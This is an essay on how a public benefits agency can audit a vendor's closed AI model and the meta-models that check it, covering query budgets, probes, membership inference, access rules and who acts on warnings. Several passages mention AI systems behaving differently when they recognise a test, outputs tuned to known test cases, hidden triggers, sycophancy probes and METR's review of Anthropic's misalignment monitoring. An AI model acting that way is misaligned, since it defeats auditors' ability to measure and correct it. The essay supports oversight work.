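Finding a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 inputs by querying a closed system at random takes about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of success. With 100,000 queries the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 0.3%. Le Merrer and colleagues give a few hundred queries as a typical budget for image systems whose inputs each consist of about 150,000 numbers.

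By the same formula, an auditor who runs n random queries and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 queries that limit is 1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 affected claims a year at the benefits agency.

Sending the queries may be easy, but somebody has to recognise a wrong answer. Caseworkers who decided 300,000 claims at 20 minutes each would need 100,000 hours, a year's work for more than 60 people. A computer can do the checking if the agency tests a precise rule instead, such as that two claims identical except for the claimant's sex must get the same score. Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of a travel site that is supposed to list flights from cheapest to most expensive. An auditor who finds a more expensive flight above a cheaper one has proved that the list is out of order, without needing to know which flight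 is best. Many things an agency cares about, such as whether a refusal was reasonable, cannot be written as a precise rule.

At the benefits agency, a fault in 1 of 100,000 claims affects about one person a year, and the agency has bigger problems. A tax authority that scored 150 million returns with an equally rare fault would get 1,500 of them wrong. A fault also will not stay rare if people can trigger it on purpose, for example once claimants learn that a certain phrase in the comments box gets a claim approved. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that query-only methods do not reliably find such hidden triggers.

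An auditor who knows where to look needs far fewer queries. If a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 claims occurs only among those with a foreign employer, and these are 1 in 1,000 of all claims, then it affects 1 in 100 of that group, and about 300 queries aimed at the group should be enough to find it. The vendor's own test results might help the auditor identify that group, so they are worth requesting even if the vendor will never release the model.

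All these figures are based on the assumption that the model handles a test query as it handles a real claim. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that some AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can replace it overnight. If it does so without telling the agency, the 300,000 queries, the surrogate, the error rates by group and the error predictor's recall will all still describe the old model.

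A log can also mix outputs from different versions of a model. Tan and colleagues studied Lending Club's scores for five years of loans, and the online lender updates its models periodically. A surrogate trained on such a log may imitate a mixture of versions that never existed as a single model. The data included the year of each loan, which lets a surrogate account for some of the changes between versions.

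The agency can watch for changes to the model by submitting the same 1,000 claims every week. If an update alters the scores of 0.3% of all claims, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 1,000 scores will change. If it alters 0.1%, the chance is 63%. The model may therefore have changed even when all 1,000 scores stay the same. Chatbots are harder to watch because the same question can produce different wording each time, so the agency would have to ask each question repeatedly and compare the range of answers from week to week.

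The vendor should not know which claims are in the test set. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a system's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

### What a model's internals add

Gradients let an auditor search for faults directly instead of waiting for a random query to hit one. A gradient measures how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A program can use it to alter a claim step by step, making the change that moves the score most each time, until the model refuses somebody who obviously qualifies. Casper and colleagues cite many studies in which such attacks found weaknesses faster than query-only searches. The advantage is smaller for language models, because words can't change by tiny amounts and some query-only methods are competitive.

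Activations allow a different kind of test. Suppose the agency worries that its chatbot infers from a claimant's phrasing that she is an immigrant, and gives her a less complete answer. An auditor can train a classifier, often called a probe, on the chatbot's activations:

1. Collect 2,000 questions, half from immigrants and half from other people, on the same topics.
2. Run them through the chatbot and record its activations at one stage of the calculation.
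3. Train a simple classifier on most of the recordings to tell the two groups apart.
4. Test it on the rest.

The classifier is usually a weighted sum turned into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, and w and b are the weights and the constant that the classifier learns. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the chatbot's activations contain the information, though the chatbot may not use it. The auditor can check whether it does by altering the activations in the direction of w and seeing whether the chatbot's answers get worse.

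If the classifier is right only half the time, the auditor has some evidence that the chatbot doesn't detect the difference. Casper and colleagues make this argument about a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. Even if sample conversations contain no flattery, the model might still flatter users in other conversations, whereas a failed classifier suggests that the model lacks the information it would need to do so. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

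An auditor can also train such a classifier to predict errors, using activations from right and wrong answers. This requires the same labelled cases as any other error predictor.

Access to a model's internals helps much more when the model has been withheld than when nobody understands how it works. As of 2024, researchers had thoroughly explained how neural networks perform some simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues describe doing the same for large models as an open challenge.

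### Testing whether a model learned from someone's file

Some faults lie in the data the vendor used to train the model. A *membership-inference test* estimates whether a particular record was in that data. Models tend to fit their training records slightly better than new ones, so unusually high confidence in the recorded answer to a claim is a sign that the claim was in the training data.

Suppose the agency's contract forbids the vendor to train on the claims it scores. When a new version arrives, the agency submits 10,000 old claims and counts how many receive a confidence score above a threshold that only 1% of claims the vendor has never seen exceed. If the vendor complied, about 100 should exceed it. If 1,000 do, the vendor has very probably trained on the old claims. The unseen claims used to set the threshold must come from the same period and the same mix of claimants as the old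 ones, or the test may detect differences between the two sets of claims rather than training.

A claimant checking her own file would learn much less. In this example the test flags only 10% of the claims that the vendor used, so a negative result is almost no evidence that hers was not among them. In 2025 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, started the PANAME project to develop software for testing whether AI models reveal personal data from their training.

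An auditor with the training data could search it for problems. Such searches have found things that developers overlooked. Casper and colleagues cite two that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material in widely used data sets.

### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues conclude that audits needing a high level of scrutiny should include access to the system's internals and background material, and that every audit should state what access the auditor had. Stating the access would take suppliers little effort and would help government buyers immediately, because a claim such as "an independent auditor found no bias" could be based on 300 queries or on six months with the training data.

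Suppliers have resisted giving auditors deeper access to their systems. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument has some merit for source code, which contains little of what a model has learned, but it does not extend to weights, training data or internal test results.

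*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for queries. It treats query (black-box) access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give direct evidence of how the system behaves, work on any type of model and carry less risk than stronger access. It doesn't settle which situations require more access. A buyer could therefore accept both papers by requiring query access in every contract, and access to the system's internals where errors would do serious harm.

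Suppliers mainly object that auditors could leak trade secrets, or a model that criminals could misuse. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard. The supplier can give the auditor a mock version of the model for developing test programs, then run those programs on its own servers and return only the results. It can host auditors in a secure room, much as nuclear facilities admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Or it can bind them with confidentiality terms like those in financial auditing. The server method needs care because some results that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues also observe that AI companies routinely hire researchers from one another, so their own staff may pose a bigger risk of leaks than auditors would.

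### What outside reviewers saw at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has provided a rare comparison of what the public and a reviewer can read about a company's monitoring. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of the models, partly with automated checks. The public version leaves out some material.

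Reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

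This is a single case, and withheld evidence could just as well be reassuring. Still, a government department deciding whether to rely on the company's monitoring would have had only the more favourable version. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could not have noticed an example missing from that report too. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither.

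Later engagements work differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

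- Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- METR, in the highest tier, has employee-like access and similar publication rights.

Giving the reviewer more access did not ensure that readers learned the reasons for its conclusions. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and describe the kinds of evidence they covered, so readers know how much of the argument they must take on trust.

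Few public bodies could negotiate anything similar, so most may have to rely on reviews like these. Reuters notes that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose the reviewers.

### Whether an opaque meta-model adds a second unknown

An agency that checks a closed model with an LLM judge or a large neural network depends on two systems whose workings it can't inspect. This hardly matters for estimating an error rate, as long as caseworkers decide a random sample of cases afresh.

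Being able to read the error predictor matters more when something changes. Suppose it has learned that claims on an old paper form are often wrong, and the agency is about to withdraw the form. Staff who can read the predictor will know in advance that it is about to lose this signal. Otherwise they will find out months later, from the next random sample. A reviewer also works faster if she knows why the predictor flagged a claim. An LLM judge will give a reason, but she can use it only as a suggestion of where to look, since it may have little to do with how the judge reached its decision.

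Readable predictors need not be much worse. On the four data sets that Tan and colleagues used, the readable models predicted outcomes about as well as random forests, which are much harder to follow:

| Data | AUROC, readable model | AUROC, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Lending Club | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Chicago police | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| New York police stops | 0.85 | 0.87 |

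These models predicted what people would do, not where another model would err, and all four data sets are tables of facts, like the benefits agency's data. Free text is harder to reduce to a few readable columns. ADeLe's ratings of what a task demands are one attempt, but a random forest combines them, so the features are easier to understand than the predictor.

A meta-model that the agency buys as a service can also change without notice. If the share of flagged claims jumps from 13.5% to 18% in a month, the benefits model, the meta-model or the claims may have changed. To find out which, the agency can resubmit its 1,000 fixed claims to the benefits model and see whether the scores change. It can then run the meta-model on the same claims with their old scores and see whether the flags change. If neither changes, the claims are the most likely cause. An agency that builds its own meta-model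 and keeps a copy of every version can skip the second check.

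## Who acts on a warning and who answers for the meta-model

When the share of flagged claims jumps from 13.5% to 18%, someone at the benefits agency has to notice, find the cause and decide whether to keep the benefits model running. A meta-model protects claimants only if its warnings reach a person with the time and authority to act on them.

### From a warning to a decision

The agency should settle who receives each kind of warning before the first one arrives. It might adopt rules like these:

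| Warning | Who receives it | Time limit | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error predictor flags one claim | A caseworker | Five working days, or one if a refusal could cost someone their home | Decide the claim afresh |
| The share of flagged claims jumps | The manager who runs the benefits model | Two working days | Send one type of claim to caseworkers, or go back to the previous version |
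| A random sample shows more errors than the agreed limit | The official who accepted the system's risk | One working day | Suspend the benefits model |

US policy leaves most of these details to the agency. OMB requires a plan for discontinuing any high-impact system that performs badly, and wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept risk. It asks for "timely" human review but sets no number of days.

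A time limit is realistic only if there are enough staff. Three caseworkers can decide about 56 claims per working day, and the predictor normally flags about 54. If it starts flagging 18% of claims, or 72 a day, about 940 claims will be waiting after 60 working days, which is more than three weeks' work. The rules therefore have to cover what happens when a deadline passes. If the vendor's score takes effect automatically, the agency will refuse people despite having reason to doubt those refusals.

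Suspending the whole model has a similar problem, because the agency would need 21 caseworkers to replace it and has three. An official may therefore hesitate to suspend it even when the evidence is strong. Suspending it only for self-employed parents under 25, for whom it is wrong 15% of the time, would be much easier. They make 2,000 claims a year, and deciding all of them by hand would take less than half of one caseworker's time.

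For each claim, the agency should record the versions of both models, the score, whether the predictor flagged it and what any caseworker decided. For warnings about the whole system, it should record who received the warning and why they acted or did nothing. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether an official considered and dismissed a warning or nobody opened it.

A claimant whose claim is refused needs to know that software scored it, whether a person looked at it and how to ask for a human review. The agency should not add that a second system found no problem, because the claimant might take that as a reason not to appeal, and about 1,000 of the year's errors are in unflagged claims. If the agency later finds that the model was unfair to a group, it should contact everyone in that group whose claim it refused, since few of them will have complained.

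### How far financial supervisors have come

The public bodies that supervise banks and other financial firms have good reason to use meta-models, because many of those firms use models to decide who gets credit. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Two in ten authorities reported advanced AI adoption, compared with four in ten financial firms. Among authorities, the share was about 33% in advanced economies and 10% elsewhere.

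Many authorities also know little about the AI they oversee. Only 24% collect data on how much the industry uses it, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. Half rank algorithmic bias among the top five risks, but only 5% collect data on it. They can't rely on firms to check for bias, since 65% of the firms that answered said they do not monitor their models for it.

Supervisors that use AI mostly use it to examine firms rather than the firms' models. The most common use in the survey was detecting market misconduct, which 31% of authorities had deployed or were testing, followed by supervising controls on money laundering, at 27%. None of the 28 uses in the survey is specifically for checking a firm's AI, although the inspections category could include it.

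According to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is building AI into its supervision as it prepares to check about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) describes an inspector general's office that uses a chatbot to review interview transcripts and other inspection records. ECB Banking Supervision, the euro area's bank supervisor, examined how 13 banks use AI by sending them questions and then holding workshops.

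The clearest case of a regulator using machine learning on firms' own models comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders in four steps:

1. Examiners compared the lenders' decisions and prices across racial groups, and found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. Some of the credit-scoring models contributed to the gap.
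2. They used open-source debiasing software to build alternatives, keeping the lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm.
3. They compared each alternative with the original. For most of the models, at least one alternative seemed able to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well.
4. They told the lenders to search for less discriminatory models themselves and to document the results.

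The examiners reached their judgement by comparing the original models with alternatives that the software produced. This evidence is persuasive because a lender can hardly argue that its business needs the disparity if another model predicts defaults equally well without it. But the CFPB did not name the lenders or publish the size of the gaps, so outsiders can't check how large the improvements were.

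Examiners found that car lenders had not checked whether the reasons in their refusal letters were accurate. Some of those lenders' models used over a thousand variables. A benefits agency that takes the reasons in its letters from a model's score should check that they are accurate too.

The CFPB's work is a precedent, but it may not be current practice. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the bureau published it on the last Friday before the change of administration in January 2025. FinTech Global's *Regulators' AI tools face the accountability test* states that several authorities are "quietly using AI to supervise AI", but it names none and relies on a company that sells compliance software. A lack of skills is one obstacle. In a December 2025 study cited by S&P Global, 54% of 148 supervisors said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools.

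### Whether the rules cover the meta-model

OMB's memorandum has no exemption for AI that checks other AI. It excludes a product that is the target of an enforcement action, but covers AI that an agency uses to carry out the action. If the CFPB repeated its examinations today, the memorandum would cover its debiasing software but not the lenders' models.

The stricter duties apply only to high-impact uses, and it is debatable whether the error predictor's output is a principal basis for decisions. When the predictor flags a claim, a caseworker decides afresh, so the flag is hardly a basis for the result. But the vendor's score stands without review on any claim the predictor doesn't flag. Under the memorandum, AI can create risk when it "silently declines to take an action", which describes the 86,500 unflagged claims well.

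The agency could reply that the vendor's score is the basis for those decisions, and that under the memorandum, AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. It might also cite a precedent from hiring, where the government's personnel office said that AI for quality control before a job offer probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

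Whether the predictor is treated as high-impact should arguably depend on what it replaced. The case for doing so is much stronger if caseworkers used to review every claim, because the predictor then took human review away from 86,500 people. If nobody reviewed any claims before, it gave 13,500 people a review they would not have had.

If the predictor is high-impact, the agency has to test it before use, which would mean measuring its recall and false-positive rate on claims with known answers. The impact assessment would have to compare it with the existing process, such as random review. Because monitoring has to detect changes in context, the agency should also retest the predictor whenever the vendor updates the benefits model. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Only that officer can waive a requirement, and the officer must do so in writing,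 report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. According to National Law Review, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

Collins (2026), in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, reports that federal guidance does not clearly explain how to evaluate and audit AI that processes sensitive information. An error predictor that uses claimants' files is one such system, so agencies would have to work out some of the testing themselves.

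The EU AI Act has no separate category for such tools either, so the agency would apply the ordinary tests for the high-risk tier. The exception for detecting patterns in past human decisions fits badly, because the predictor checks a machine's decisions. The exception for preparatory work fits the flagged claims but not the others, because no person assesses those. The agency would also have to show that the predictor does not profile people. It could argue that the predictor evaluates the decision and not the claimant, but this is hard to maintain if the predictor uses the claimant's earnings and family circumstances.

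A cautious agency would therefore treat the predictor as high-risk. By December 2027 the agency would need technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. If it built the predictor itself, it would have a provider's duties as well as a user's. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the amended Act extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help an agency search for groups that a system treats worse.

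### Caseworkers who trust the score

A common objection is that human review becomes a formality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US body that advises agencies on procedure, Karanicolas (2024) calls putting a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. The report is a legal and policy analysis, so it does not measure how often reviewers defer to a score.

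An agency can measure this with its own experiment. It takes 400 old claims that the benefits model decided wrongly, mixes them into the ordinary work of caseworkers who have not seen them, and shows the vendor's score on a random half. Suppose the caseworkers correctly decide 90% of the claims without the score and 75% of those with it. Showing the score then lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22.

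Deference of that size would undo much of the predictor's benefit. If caseworkers corrected only 75% of the 4,000 flagged errors, 1,000 would remain. Caseworkers might also defer to the flag and assume that something is wrong. If they overturned 5% of the 9,500 sound decisions flagged, they would create 475 new errors. The review would then remove a net 2,525 errors instead of 4,000. The agency would not see the shortfall in its records, because it uses the caseworkers' decisions as ground truth.

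The simplest remedy is to hide the vendor's score until the caseworker has recorded a decision. Hiding the flag is harder, because even if the agency mixes in 865 unflagged claims from its random sample, 94% of the queue will be flagged, and caseworkers will know it. The agency can also measure how often caseworkers disagree by having a second caseworker decide some of the same claims without knowing the first one's answer.

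Training might also help, but American Banker cites a finding that only 12% of financial authorities make it mandatory. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggest that keeping overall accountability is more important than relying on human reviewers. Accountability and review are compatible, because an official who must answer for the error rate has a reason to find out whether the reviews work.

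### Incentives to look safe

A stricter label brings more work, so agencies have a reason to avoid it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 US agencies how they had met the April 2026 deadline for high-impact uses. Some had completed the requirements, while others had reclassified uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to the pre-deployment stage or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements.

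These changes may be legitimate. Under the policy, agencies are supposed to retire tools that cannot meet the standard, and a first classification can be mistaken. But a reader of the inventory can't tell whether an agency was correcting a mistake or evading the rules unless the agency publishes its reasons. The memorandum requires a public summary whenever an agency decides that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition.

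A similar problem can arise inside an agency. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials, and some said teams reduced the scope of projects before showing them to compliance staff. As with the HHS entry about migrant children's cases, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the system itself changed.

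Managers can also make a meta-model's results look better by raising the cut-off. If the benefits agency reports only how many claims the predictor flags, a higher cut-off will look like an improvement even though the benefits model has not changed. The error rate from a random sample of all claims does not depend on the cut-off, so it is the better figure to publish.

A clean result can do harm even if nobody manipulates it. An agency under pressure to save money may take a low number of flags as a reason to stop checking by hand, and then lose its only means of finding out what the predictor misses. In a milder case of premature reassurance, a NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in development and the independent review as unfinished. Karanicolas makes the related point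 that risk assessments are better suited to predictable, measurable harms than to unexpected ones.

The agency can protect itself by fixing the budget for random human audits in advance, so that a good result from the meta-model does not lead to cuts. It should publish the predictor's recall with its range, the size and date of the sample, and how many warnings led to a change. Outsiders could then see whether the evidence was thin or out of date.

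### Who checks the checker

A model that checks other models needs checking too, and adding a third model to do this would leave that one unchecked. FinTech Global considers several questions unanswered everywhere, including who reviews a supervisor's own models and who is liable when they cause harm. It also warns that a model trained on past enforcement cases will direct the most scrutiny to areas regulators have already examined.

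The chain can end with people deciding a random sample of cases, because this measures the errors of the benefits model and the predictor without relying on either. People also make mistakes, which is another reason to have some claims decided twice. If the manager responsible for the benefits model also chooses the predictor, sets its cut-off and draws the sample, that manager is in effect assessing their own work.

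### Where to put the meta-model

An agency could run the meta-model itself or leave it to an outside body:

| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Has the claims and the staff every day | Judges its own system | Yes |
| A regulator | Has legal powers to demand information | Often lacks the skills, and may have no authority over a public agency | Depends on the law |
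| The national audit office | Independent of the agency | Checks only occasionally | Usually limited to recommendations |
| A private assurer | Can supply scarce skills | Depends on the client for its fee | Only if a contract grants it |

A flagged claim needs a decision within days, which is a reason to have the agency act on warnings. The officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed said that separate units oversee a project when it starts or changes, and that this oversight mostly ends once the units approve it. This suits a one-off approval but not a system that makes decisions every day. Schmitz and colleagues propose spreading oversight through the departments that use the AI, with central coordination. Their evidence is limited to six officials from one country, all recruited through a course that the first author coordinated, and their study was about AI agents. But their argument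 about continuous oversight applies equally to error predictors.

Audit offices are more independent, but they need new skills. The UK's National Audit Office wrote a guide to auditing machine learning with its counterparts in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany. The office says auditors need to understand common coding languages and cloud services as well as the models. Audit offices' recommendations can also take time to work. According to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, the Small Business Administration had used machine learning since at least 2021 but first published an inventory in March 2026. GAO told it to set up reporting procedures, and the agency agreed. In September 2026, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* reported that the agency's inspector general was calling for an AI governance board and better classification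 of high-impact uses.

The American rules also have a gap, because OMB's memorandum does not apply to GAO. If GAO ran a meta-model to check other agencies, it would not have to meet the standards it was checking them against. GAO could adopt those standards voluntarily, which would make its findings harder to dismiss.

Private firms could supply some of the missing skills. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But independent third-party assurers are a relatively small part of that market and face many barriers. The government that published the roadmap has since left office. An agency that hires an assurer should pay the same fee whatever the assurer finds and keep the right to publish the findings.

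For the benefits agency, dividing the work seems better than giving it all to one body. Caseworkers would handle the flags. A unit outside the benefits programme would own the predictor, set the cut-off, draw the random sample and publish the results. A private firm could help if the unit lacked the skills. The audit office would repeat the sample every year or two.

Somebody still has to answer for a mistake that all of them miss. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators but only 18% of firms placed the main responsibility for AI on the financial institution that uses it. Firms more often preferred to decide case by case. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) quotes the survey report's warning that the regulators' position becomes harder to apply when outside vendors provide and manage autonomous systems. Public agencies have less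 room to share the blame, because a claimant who is wrongly refused did not choose the vendor and has no contract with it. The official who accepted the risk of the benefits model should therefore also sign for the predictor, after seeing its measured error rates.
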